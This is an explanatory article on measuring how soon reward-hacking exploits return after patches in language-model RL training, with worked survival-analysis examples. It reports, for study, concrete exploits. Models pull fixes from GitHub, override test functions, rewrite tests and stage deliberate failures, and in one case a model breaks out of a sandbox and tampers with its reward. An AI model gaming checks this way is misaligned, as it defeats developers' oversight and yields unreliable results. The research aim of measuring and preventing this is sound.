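# Metrics for exploit recurrence: time to first exploit, hazard curves and exploit diversity

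## What is measured when an exploit returns after a patch

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that whatever earned a high reward becomes more likely. The task, its files and tools, and the scoring program make up the environment. Most environments have flaws, and a model can earn reward through a flaw without doing the intended task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and each way of doing it is an exploit. Developers who notice an exploit usually write a patch, a change to the environment or its reward meant to fix the flaw, and continue training. Sometimes the model then starts to earn reward through an exploit again.

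*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit returning after a patch during the training of a language model with 120 billion parameters. Several of the 147 training environments gave the model a real software repository with a known bug and asked it to fix the bug. In a collection of these tasks called OpenSWE, each repository included its full git history, a record of changes that contained the human programmers' later fix. The model could therefore find the answer with a single command. The researchers rebuilt the repositories so that nothing after the starting point was reachable. In a later audit, the model fetched the repository or the finished fix from GitHub, which hosts the public originals, in 24 of 66 attempts. Those 24 attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. The team then wrote network rules that let a task download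 ordinary packages but blocked its own source code.

The gap in reward was so wide that training would have spread the habit quickly if nobody had stepped in. It is less clear when the habit began, because the account of the episode gives no count of GitHub downloads from before the researchers scrubbed the history. A few attempts may have used GitHub while the easier route was still open.

Alibaba's Qwen Team had a similar problem. According to its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team removed each repository's links to later work before training began, but in later stages of training the model began reconnecting the repository to GitHub or downloading the history with general-purpose tools. The team then blocked any command that combined a link to the repository with a network tool. Cutting off the network entirely would also have stopped legitimate work, since the model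 needs it to install packages and read documentation.

### Rollouts, steps and runs

A rollout is one attempt by the model at one task during training. In each step, the algorithm collects a batch of rollouts, compares their rewards and updates the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A run is one training process from start to stop, with its own random seed, the number that determines its random choices. For example, a run in *Arctic-SWE* (2026), an account of training on software repairs, used 128 rollouts per step, in groups of eight attempts at the same task. The developers chose to report the model from step 340, after 43,520 rollouts.

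A rare exploit can become common because the algorithm in that run scored each rollout by its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose seven honest attempts at a hard task fail and earn 0, while the eighth copies the answer and earns 1. The group average is 1/8, so the copying rollout gets +7/8 and each honest failure gets −1/8. The update makes copying more likely and the seven honest approaches less likely. Had all eight failed, every score would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from that task. An exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly where honest success is rarest, and a single lucky rollout is enough to start it. That first rewarded rollout is the discovery, which can come well before onset, the step at which exploiting rollouts first pass a stated share of all rollouts.

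### Why the return matters in practice

Flaws of this kind are common. In an experiment reported in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an attacker had one try per task to find a wrong solution that the tests would accept. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a collection of programming problems, and on 9 of 112 tasks from another collection, DeepSWE. A model in training gets far more than one try. In an early run described in *Maco-RL* (2026), rollouts that used leaked reference code made up 12.33% of all rollouts in one environment but 42.84% of those that earned a positive reward.

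Whether developers can keep up with exploits is a separate question. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) as a report that loopholes had begun to outpace repair. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". It explained that it was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and that a person had to rule on each one the systems flagged. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Such a backlog can build up even if every patch holds, so the post is not evidence of how soon exploits return to a repaired environment.

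The post is better evidence of the stakes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed computer it was working in, and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. The company's ordinary models did not take such extreme actions in the same cybersecurity simulations.

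How often environments need auditing also depends on how fast exploits return. Zarov and colleagues audited theirs every one to three days and merged 305 fixes over the whole run, not all of them for exploits. If exploits typically return within hours, that schedule is too slow, because most of the training between two audits teaches the model to exploit the environment.

### Patch, resume and watch

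To measure how soon an exploit returns, developers find an exploit, patch the flaw, resume training and count from the patch until the next exploit appears. They may count in steps, rollouts, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) or computing power used. The choice of unit matters because one step can contain dozens of rollouts or thousands.

After a patch, developers may continue training from the latest weights, go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from an earlier step) or start afresh. In February 2026 Anthropic went back three days in the training of its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, in environments altered to keep the model from learning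 it again. A model that continues from its latest weights keeps whatever it learned while the exploit was rewarded, possibly including a tendency to look for the answer instead of working it out. If the exploit returns quickly after a fresh start, that history cannot be the cause, which suggests that the environment is.

Measuring recurrence also requires several runs after the same patch, because an early return in a single run may be due to chance. Deng and colleagues trained small models on programming puzzles in 325 runs, totaling more than 75,000 steps and 19.3 million rollouts, and runs with identical settings reached onset at different steps.

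Monitoring after a patch also needs to record dates. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two exploits by the coding model of the software company Cursor. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model deliberately issued broken commands, because training discarded these examples and so never penalised them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Cursor fixed both exploits, but the paper does not establish that one appeared after the other was fixed. It is therefore good evidence that a model can find more than one exploit, but it provides no evidence about recurrence times.

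Some developers look for the next flaw before the model in training finds it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a separate "hack agent" that probes environments for leaks. The developers tighten the environments in response and run the agent again. This finds flaws sooner, but they may not be the ones that training would have rewarded first.

### Four outcomes

Recurrence means any rewarded exploit after a patch. It takes three forms, which need different repairs. A run may also end without an observed exploit.

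The old exploit may persist because the patch was incomplete, in which case a model does not need to find a new route. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives an example from the testing of finished models, not from training. Software meant to remove later history from the test repositories did so only for projects written in Python. A full clean-up fixed this, and none of the eight models tested scored higher afterwards. Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.0. On 300 tasks, the smaller drop is six tasks, which chance alone could produce, while the larger is 24 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

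A variant may also appear that uses the same flaw in a form the patch does not catch. In one environment that Zarov and colleagues audited, the model had to write a C compiler and could see a set of test programs. To catch a compiler that merely stored the right outputs, the environment also graded it on copies of those programs with changed variable names and spacing. One agent got round this by stripping names and spacing from each program before looking it up in a table of stored outputs. The table matched all 518 altered programs and earned 1,247 points, against 289 for the best honest compiler. When the researchers altered the programs more deeply, for instance by rewriting constants, the table missed 98.6% of them. They regard freshly generated programs as the only complete fix. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated rule systems,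 including ones for drug patents and credit cards. Many patches there dealt with the visible wording of a loophole, and the model adapted to the new wording but kept the same underlying scheme.

The model may instead find a new exploit through a different flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The arena originally had no edges, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers used a quirk in how the simulator applied forces to surf on top of a box to the hiders' shelter, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through a corner of the arena, where the seekers could not reach them. The ramp exploit depended partly on the patch, because the hiders could push ramps out of the arena only once it had an edge.

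It is not always this clear whether an exploit is new or a variant of an old one. The GitHub downloads in the OpenSWE tasks retrieved the same stolen fix as before, but over the network instead of from the local history.

The remaining outcome is that nobody observes another exploit before the run ends. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test of AI assistants, reports that a model in training learned to overwhelm the language model grading it. The developers added a check on the style of the answers and found it effective in preventing further reward hacking. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* likewise reports that manual inspection found exploits effectively eliminated after the second patch. Both findings depend on how good the monitoring was and apply only to the period it covered. In *Maco-RL*, training stayed stable from step 170 to step 270 after repairs to a grading fault. Even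 if stability means that no exploit had returned, this does not show whether one would have returned after step 270.

### Runs that end with nothing seen

Statisticians call a run censored when it ends before the event of interest, here a new exploit. We then know only that the time to a new exploit is longer than the observed run.

Ten hypothetical runs illustrate the difficulty. All ten resume after the same patch at step 0, and each is planned to train for 400 steps. The letters stand for exploit families, which are groups of exploits that count as one because they use the same flaw.

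| Invented run | Last step of the watch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | New exploit, family A |
| 2 | 60 | New exploit, family A |
| 3 | 60 | New exploit, family B |
| 4 | 90 | New exploit, family A |
| 5 | 100 | Run lost, none seen |
| 6 | 150 | New exploit, family B |
| 7 | 220 | New exploit, family C |
| 8 | 400 | End of plan, none seen |
| 9 | 400 | End of plan, none seen |
| 10 | 400 | End of plan, none seen |

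Averaging only the six known times gives 620/6, or about 103 steps, for a new exploit to appear. This is too low because it leaves out the four censored runs, which include the three longest runs. Treating the last step of each censored run as if an exploit had appeared there gives 1,920/10, or 192 steps. This is still too low, because the true time for each censored run is later than its last step.

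Deng and colleagues make this kind of substitution, recording the final step as the onset for any run that never reaches their threshold. They then compare medians, which the substitution doesn't affect as long as more than half of the runs reach the threshold, because a median doesn't depend on how late the latest onsets are. Run 5 is harder to handle because it stopped early, and an exploit might have appeared at step 101 or never.

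The reason a run was stopped also affects how it should be counted. Machine failures are unrelated to exploits, so a run that ends in one would probably have gone on much like the others. A run that developers stop because its rewards look suspicious was quite possibly close to an exploit, and counting it like a machine failure makes the environment look safer than it is.

There are three rival measures for a record like this. The first is the time until the first new exploit, which developers can use to judge how long they can train before they need to check again. It is usually read from a survival curve, which plots the share of runs still free of a new exploit against training. The second is the hazard, the chance of a first new exploit at a given step among runs that have had none so far. It is useful because the danger may be greatest just after a patch or may grow as the model improves.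 The third is the number of distinct exploits, which is three in the invented runs if each family counts once. This number matters because developers have less to repair when a model keeps returning to one flaw than when it finds many.

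## Measuring the time until the first new exploit

The simplest way to describe recurrence is to report when a new exploit took hold after the patch, such as at step 90. Developers can compare that number directly with their planned amount of training. Suppose exploits typically take hold at step 90 under one group of settings and at step 180 under another. A team that needs 150 steps has a clear reason to choose the second group, and a team that must use the first can plan to audit well before step 90.

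Knowing when an exploit first appeared also helps developers choose which checkpoint to return to. Anthropic could undo three days of Mythos Preview's training because it knew which checkpoint came before the unwanted behaviour. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it did not detect a tendency to exploit rewards until late in training. Because the time to first exploit is a single number that is easy to check, researchers can try to predict it before the training run starts.

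### Predicting onset before training

Deng and colleagues made this attempt with a simulator called SimHack. Their 325 runs covered 33 recipes. A recipe consists of the starting model, the order of the training tasks, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The runs took about 9,000 hours of processor time on A100 chips. Most of them used programming puzzles from the website LeetCode with a loophole in the grading. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. A model could pass without solving the puzzle by writing its own version of that function. In 20 of the runs, the model could instead pass by storing the answers to the examples printed in the puzzle.

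The researchers measured onset as t50, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. A typical step had 256 rollouts, so at least 128 of them had to exploit it. Because t50 varies between runs of the same recipe, SimHack predicts a range of onset times.

For each task, the simulator stores only how often the model solves it, exploits the loophole, or does anything else. It leaves out the model's weights. The starting rates come from sampling the model before training, 1,024 times per task for the run_tests() loophole.

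Each simulated step begins with the tasks the recipe schedules. SimHack draws random outcomes for each task, using each outcome's share as its probability, so a task with a 1% exploit share usually yields no exploit in 16 draws. It then subtracts the task's average reward from each outcome's reward, as real training does, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the task's rewards. Working code earned 3.5 points and code that ran but failed the tests earned 0.5. If one rollout in 16 exploits the loophole for 3.5 points and the other fifteen earn 0.5, the exploit scores about +3.9 and each failure about −0.3.

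These scores change the shares of every task, including tasks that the step did not use. For each task, SimHack tracks how far training has shifted the log-odds of solving it, and of exploiting it, relative to doing anything else. Call this shift Δ. Apart from some smoothing between steps, the update is:

new Δ = Δ + r × (A × Δ + b)

Here r follows the learning rate, A makes an existing shift grow or shrink, and b adds a new shift. SimHack sets A and b from the outcomes just drawn, using what it has learned about how strongly an exploit or a correct solution on one task affects the others. A shift of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The simulator converts the new odds back to shares and begins the next step.

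The researchers fitted the simulator to a few real runs by choosing the strengths of these influences that best reproduced the recorded shares at each step. They could then run the simulator 100 times on a recipe that nobody had trained and get 100 onset times.

In the main test, the researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all under one recipe, and used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. They compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when they used the median of five real runs to predict the median of the other five. SimHack's ranking of the recipes also had a higher correlation with the real ranking, at 0.85 against 0.67 for the five real runs, where 1 would mean the same order.

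SimHack's simulation beats real runs of the recipe in question, probably because the median of five runs is very noisy, while simulating a hundred runs averages out much of the chance variation. SimHack also needs little compute. The ten small runs took about 133 chip-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

The researchers used SimHack to choose the order of the training tasks. They designed several orders meant to delay exploitation, picked the four that looked best in simulation and trained real models on them. Onset came 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orders, and the share of puzzles that the model solved honestly before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Because these results come from real training, they are good evidence that the forecasts can guide a decision. But the size of the delay depends partly on the comparison, because one of the four ordinary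 orders put easy tasks first and reached onset early. The paper's abstract describes the chosen orders as training longer "without hacking", although by t50 half of the rollouts already exploit the loophole.

SimHack predicts the first onset of a known exploit in an unpatched environment, not its return after a patch. The researchers could label rollouts as exploits because they knew the loophole in advance, and the simulator learned its dynamics from runs with the same loophole open. After a patch, developers usually want to know about an exploit they have not yet seen, for which they would have no starting share and no earlier runs to fit.

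### What moves the onset

More rollouts per task can make onset earlier. In an earlier LeetCode environment with the same loophole, the same 4-billion-parameter model exploited it, or tried to, in only 0.09% of rollouts before training. At that rate, a step with 256 rollouts has about a 21% chance of containing at least one exploit or attempted exploit. With 1,024 rollouts, the largest batch that Deng and colleagues used, the chance is about 60%. But a bigger batch also uses more of the training budget, so an onset that comes after fewer steps may not come after fewer rollouts (see "Comparing results across environments").

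By the same arithmetic, the first attempt should usually come within about the first ten steps. Yet in every observed run in that earlier environment, the exploit took hold only after about 80 to 100 steps. Most of the delay was therefore probably the time training needed to make a rare behaviour common, not the time needed to find the exploit. A run there counted as exploited once exploiting rollouts outnumbered correct ones, which can happen before t50, so this figure is not directly comparable with SimHack's.

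Deng and colleagues found that changing the learning rate considerably alters the course of exploitation, even with the same starting model. A lower rate makes each update smaller, so the exploit would probably need more steps to spread.

Onset came earlier when easy tasks came first than under many other task orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard tasks for later, when correct solutions are rare and there is little honest reward to compete with an exploit the model has already found.

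Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested this idea more directly. They trained two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode puzzles with a similar loophole, and limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. They tried limits from 50 down to 10, and exploitation took over sooner at lower limits in both models. When they replaced the hardest puzzles with easier ones, Phi-4-mini never switched from solving puzzles honestly to exploiting the loophole.

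#### Why the starting rate is not enough

Deng and colleagues found that some models with a higher exploit rate before training took longer to reach onset than models with a lower rate. The experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) at first seem to show the opposite, that a higher starting rate leads to earlier onset. The company asked a model with 1 billion parameters for a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. It trained a separate model for each word, for 100 steps of 128 rollouts.

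| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps until half of the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Words that were more common at the start took over sooner, but the evidence is weaker for the rare words. All six frequencies are whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests they come from 640 sampled stories. If so, the figures for "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" are based on only one, two and three stories, respectively, and the gap between "copper" and "Tuesday" could be largely due to chance.

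Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for training to amplify. The experiment supports this for words that appeared at least once in several hundred stories, but a run of normal length may not amplify much rarer exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model on mathematics problems with another language model as the judge. Before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses used any of 14 known ways to fool such judges. When the researchers trained without raising that rate, no exploit took hold within 300 steps.

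Prime Intellect's other experiments support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the starting rate alone is not enough to predict an exploit's timing. The company kept the secret word ("silver") and the prompts the same, so the starting rate should also have been the same, and changed only how it scored the open part of the task. Half of the responses contained "silver" by step 38 when the model had to pass every check at once, which it almost never did. This took 47 steps when only the easiest check counted, which the model passed from the start, and 77 steps when the score was the average of seven checks, on which the model could gradually improve.

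In this experiment, the exploit began earlier on both very hard and very easy tasks, whereas Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take hold only on hard problems. The difference probably comes from how the exploits were rewarded. Prime Intellect added the reward for "silver" to the task reward, so a model that already had full marks could still gain by using the word. On Lyu and colleagues' mathematics problems, fooling the judge earned the same reward as a correct answer, so a model that could already solve a problem had little to gain.

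The starting rate also doesn't measure whether an exploit works. Wu and Tang's models tried to rewrite the tests in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step, but most attempts failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. The models then tried to solve the puzzles honestly for a while. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now with print statements that always passed, and this exploit became dominant. The pattern appeared in all five seeds of both models.

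Lyu and colleagues combined the two factors into one number, which they call exposure. It is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts

They first fine-tuned the model on data that contained known exploits, so that each would occur often enough to study. In one pair of runs they planted two exploits, a claim that a theorem proved the answer correct and a fake system message telling the judge to approve. In the first run, the claim made up 1.40% of responses before training and the fake message 1.87%, but the judge accepted the claim on 90% of problems and the fake message on only 30%. With 256 rollouts per step, this gave exposures of 3.2 for the claim and 1.4 for the fake message. The claim took hold first, at step 60, although it was initially rarer. It also took hold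 first in the other run.

Exposure also predicted when exploits took hold. Across 14 cases in the main experiment, its correlation with the onset step was −0.84, compared with −0.51 for the starting rate alone. The onset step was roughly 280 divided by the exposure, so an exploit with twice the exposure took hold in about half the time. In six later runs with only two planted exploits, onset came earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

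The data a model learns from before reinforcement learning can change both factors. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had models solve number puzzles in an environment where they could also alter the puzzle or its test. They fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed an exploit. Models that saw 10% or 20% began exploiting earliest, and those that saw 5% were slowest. The number of examples stayed the same, so the difference must come from the share that showed an exploit.

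#### How far a patch moves it

Lyu and colleagues also tested something close to a patch. In two runs, they blocked the exploit that had taken hold first and trained again from the same starting point. Another exploit took over, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. They checked the model every 10 steps, so these delays are one and two checks long. The test was small, and they restarted training instead of continuing from a model that had already learned to exploit. Still, the result suggests that blocking the leading exploit gains little time when several exploits have similar exposures.

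### Means, medians and runs without an onset

A single time for a recipe summarises several runs, including those with no new exploit. Deng and colleagues record those runs at the last step of training. The ten invented runs in the previous section show how much this choice can matter. Three of them reached step 400 without a new exploit, and run 5 was lost at step 100. The table compares two ways of recording run 5, both of which record the three complete runs at step 400.

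| Summary | Run 5 entered at step 100 | Run 5 entered at step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the six observed times | 103 | 103 |
| Mean of all ten runs | 192 | 222 |
| Median of all ten runs | 125 | 185 |
| 20th percentile of all ten runs | 60 | 60 |

The mean of the observed times leaves out the longest runs, and both means of all ten runs depend on the planned run length. If the developers had planned 800 steps and still seen no further exploits, the three complete runs would have counted as 800 steps each, raising the mean by 120 steps.

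The median does not have this problem here, because the three complete runs lie beyond the middle of the list. Run 5 still causes difficulty because it stopped before the middle. The median is about 125 steps if run 5 would have produced an exploit just after step 100, but 185 if it would not have produced one until after step 220. Entering 400 for run 5, which lasted only 100 steps, assumes the later exploit and gives the more reassuring median of 185. The Kaplan-Meier method, which the section "Measuring the hazard at each stage of training" explains, uses run 5 only for the steps that developers watched.

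The median also fails when most runs never reach the threshold. If six of ten runs show no exploit in 400 steps, the median is 400. If the same six stay clean for 800 steps, the median is 800. The median equals the training budget in both cases, so two recipes can look equally safe even if six runs stayed clean under one and all ten under the other.

Something like this probably happened in SimHack's main test. One of the eight recipes, baseline_lr3e5, had a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, less than half the usual 7 × 10⁻⁵. For this recipe, both SimHack and the five real runs had an error of exactly zero for the median and the 20th percentile. Ten independent runs are unlikely to all reach onset at the same step. Probably none of them reached it and all ten were recorded at the last step, though this explanation is not in the paper. The same rule would then have given the simulated runs the same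 value.

If that is right, the recipe is weak evidence of how well either method predicts onset. Without it, the average errors rise to about 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the five real runs. SimHack's lead stays about the same, but the two rank correlations also include one recipe that was easy to rank. Better evidence on slow recipes would require longer runs, since the larger model's runs with the run_tests() loophole averaged only 193 steps.

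For safety, the 20th percentile is often a better summary than the median. About 80% of runs have a later onset, so it gives a cautious estimate of how long training can continue. It also depends less on censored runs; in the invented example, it is 60 steps however one enters run 5. But it rests on a few early runs, so it needs more runs in total to be reliable.

Deng and colleagues also tested SimHack on this percentile, with a score that counts an overestimate four times as heavily as an equal underestimate. Overestimates are worse because they lead developers to train for too long. SimHack averaged 0.079 and the five real runs averaged 0.083, where lower is better. SimHack did better on four recipes and worse on three. Its clear advantage in predicting the typical run therefore almost disappears for runs where an exploit appears early, which are the runs that would catch developers by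 surprise.

### What one number hides

Even a well-chosen summary hides how widely runs differ. The 23.5% error of the five real runs measures this variation, because it compares two groups of runs that used the same recipe. For a recipe that put the most exploitable tasks last, the two groups differed by 44.5% on average. Lyu and colleagues therefore give a range with each prediction. For one run they predicted onset at step 82, with a 90% range from step 44 to step 153. The exploit took hold at step 60, so a developer who waited until step 82 to check would have been too late, but checking at the lower end of the range would have been in time.

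Reporting a single time also leaves out how many runs never exploit. In the main experiment by Lyu and colleagues, an exploit took hold in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems with planted exploits and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit the environment, so reporting just their onset times would misrepresent the other six.

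EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty. The group built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than expected to train models to exploit them with reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models that learn to exploit one problem tend not to do the same on others. Yet the model that exploited the LeetCode loophole in every observed run was also a Qwen 3 model. One possible reason for the difference is that the same exploit worked on every LeetCode problem, so each success made the model more likely to use it on all the others.

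The time of onset also doesn't indicate how serious an exploit is. Deng and colleagues count a rollout as an exploit if the model writes a test that is too weak, even when its solution is correct. It would be a nuisance if half of the rollouts did this. In simulations, a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on exploitable environments attacked other systems. If a model started doing that, developers would want to know about the first case rather than wait until half of all rollouts did it.

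Finally, the number does not identify the exploit. Two of the models that Khalifa and colleagues trained ended up exploiting most of the puzzles, so both would have a t50. One learned to exploit through reinforcement learning alone, and it changed the target number to one it could easily reach. The other had first seen examples of exploits, and it rewrote the test so that any answer passed. Developers would have to check answers against the original puzzle to prevent the first exploit, but they could prevent the second just by protecting the test file.

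The exploit that takes hold first may not be the one that lasts. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues planted a common exploit and a rarer one that the judge accepted more often, and the common one took hold first every time. In three runs, the rarer one took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later, and by step 300 it had replaced the common one. In those three runs, a developer who recorded only the first onset would have patched an exploit that the model no longer used.

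## Measuring the hazard at each stage of training

Two recipes can have the same median onset and still need different supervision. Suppose that under a steady recipe, each run has a 0.46% chance of a first new exploit at every step. Under a late recipe, no new exploits appear until step 140, and then most runs begin to exploit within 20 steps. Both could have a median of 150 steps, but by step 50 about 21% of the steady runs would already have a new exploit, compared with none of the late ones. Developers would have to audit the steady recipe from the start, but could wait until about step 130 to audit the late one.

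Survival analysis, the statistics of how long an event takes to happen, can distinguish these recipes. It estimates the hazard at each stage of training and includes each run for as long as it was observed. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (Kaplan and Meier, 1958) mentions patients who lose contact with their doctors and vacuum tubes whose tests end early because somebody else needs the equipment. A training run that ends because the compute budget runs out is incomplete in much the same way as the vacuum tube test.

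### From ten runs to a curve

Let T be the number of steps from the patch to the first new exploit. The survival function is the chance that a run is still free of new exploits after step t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the chance that the first new exploit comes at step t, given that none came earlier:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The cumulative hazard H(t) is the sum of the hazards from step 1 to step t. It can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. A run survives to step t only if it survives every step on the way, so S(t) is the product of 1 − h over the steps up to t. When the hazards are small, S(t) is close to e^(−H(t)).

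The Kaplan-Meier method estimates S(t) from runs of unequal length. At each step where one or more runs show their first exploit, it multiplies the survival estimate so far by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of runs still under observation and free of exploits just before that step, and d is the number that show their first exploit at that step. The Nelson-Aalen method adds up the fractions d/n to estimate the cumulative hazard. The calculation for the ten invented runs follows.

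| Step | Runs at risk | New exploits | Survival (Kaplan-Meier) | Cumulative hazard (Nelson-Aalen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 60 | 9 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| 90 | 7 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 220 | 4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Run 5, which the developers lost at step 100, counts as at risk at steps 40, 60 and 90 and then drops out. Neither it nor the three clean runs need an assumed time of first exploit. Survival first falls below one half at step 150, so the median is 150 steps, between the medians of 125 and 185 from the two extreme guesses about run 5.

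The area under the curve up to step 400 gives a mean that doesn't depend on guesses about later steps. Here it is about 213, so on average, a run goes through about 213 of its first 400 steps before a new exploit appears.

Short runs are also useful under this method. In Kaplan and Meier's example, testers follow 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for only one. Of the 1,100 items, 280 survive the first year, or 25.5%. The testers follow 30 of those survivors through the second year, and half survive it. The estimated chance of surviving both years is therefore 0.255 × 0.5, or about 13%. Developers could combine many short training runs with a few long ones in the same way.

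The method assumes that the reason observation of a run ends is unrelated to when its first exploit would occur. Kaplan and Meier warn that this assumption "deserves careful scrutiny". If the developers had stopped run 5 because its rewards looked suspicious, they could calculate the final survival estimate for both extremes. Counting the run as an exploit at step 100 lowers the estimate from 0.36 to 0.30, while assuming it would have stayed clean to step 400 raises it to 0.40. Reporting both limits shows how much the estimate depends on the assumption.

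### Reading the shape of the hazard

The hazard at a single step is too noisy to estimate from ten runs, but developers can average it over longer stretches. The ten runs completed a total of 1,920 steps under observation, called run-steps, and produced six exploits, or 3.1 per 1,000 run-steps. The rate was 4.7 per 1,000 in each run's first 100 steps (four exploits in 850 run-steps) and 1.9 per 1,000 afterwards (two in 1,070).

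On these figures, the hazard falls by more than half after step 100, but the evidence is weak because even with a constant hazard, at least four of the six exploits would occur in the first 100 steps about a quarter of the time.

The average hazard can fall clearly even when no individual run is becoming safer. Suppose half of all runs are vulnerable, with a constant hazard of 10 per 1,000 steps, and the other half never exploit. The average hazard starts at 5 per 1,000. After 100 steps, about 63% of the vulnerable runs have exploited and left the group at risk, so the average among the remaining runs is 2.7. After 200 steps it is 1.2, although the hazard for each remaining vulnerable run is still 10. A team that relaxed its audits after step 200 because of this curve would be making a mistake if its own run were vulnerable.

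Developers can partly check whether a falling hazard only reflects vulnerable runs dropping out. To do this, they group runs by features known at the start, such as the checkpoint or the order of tasks, and estimate the hazard separately for each group. If the hazard falls overall but stays level within the groups, the vulnerable runs have probably dropped out.

In some experiments the hazard rises instead. *Steering RL Training* reports that in the LeetCode environment the exploit took hold in every observed run after about 80 to 100 steps, so the hazard of onset must have been close to zero at first and then very high. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) reports that simpler reinforcement learning agents began exploiting in the middle of training, between episodes 200 and 800, and attributes the delay to the skill the agents first had to acquire.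 It classifies 67% of cases as gradual, 24% as sudden and 9% as intermittent. Averaging the hazard over the whole of training would hide this rise.

### How sampling sets the hazard

For discovery, the first rollout in which an exploit earns reward, a simple formula gives the hazard. Suppose that each of N independent rollouts in a step has a chance p of a rewarded exploit. One rollout misses with probability 1 − p and all N miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

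h = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.00001, or one rollout in 100,000, and 256 rollouts per step, the hazard is about 0.26% per step and the median wait is 271 steps. With 1,024 rollouts per step, the median wait falls to 68 steps. The median wait is about 69,000 rollouts in both cases.

The formula overstates the hazard when the exploit works on only a few tasks and the batch includes several attempts at each task. Suppose a model exploits one task in 1,000 in half of its attempts and never exploits the rest. Its average p is 0.0005, which gives a hazard of 12% for 256 independent rollouts. But if the 256 rollouts are eight attempts at each of 32 tasks, the batch contains the vulnerable task only about 3% of the time, so the hazard is about 3%.

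#### From discovery to onset

A model may discover an exploit that never takes hold. Lyu and colleagues trained one model without planting any exploits in it, against a judge that was easy to fool. The known tricks appeared in 5 of its 76,800 responses and never took hold. In the runs where an exploit did take hold, it had earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. Once an exploit begins to spread, onset follows quickly. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the secretly rewarded word "silver" went from almost no responses to about half of them in roughly 20 steps.

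If onset takes hundreds of rewards, its hazard cannot be constant. It must be near zero while rewards accumulate and then climb. Lyu and colleagues' statistical results fit this picture. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a known condition multiplies the hazard without assuming anything about how the hazard changes over time:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here x is the condition, h₀(t) is the hazard when x is zero, and e^β is the hazard ratio, the factor that multiplies the hazard when x increases by 1. The estimate of β comes from the order of events. Suppose five runs are still at risk and one has double the hazard of each of the others. If one of the five now exploits, the chance that it is the run with the higher hazard is 2/(2 + 4), or a third. The estimate is the β that makes the observed sequence of such outcomes most likely.

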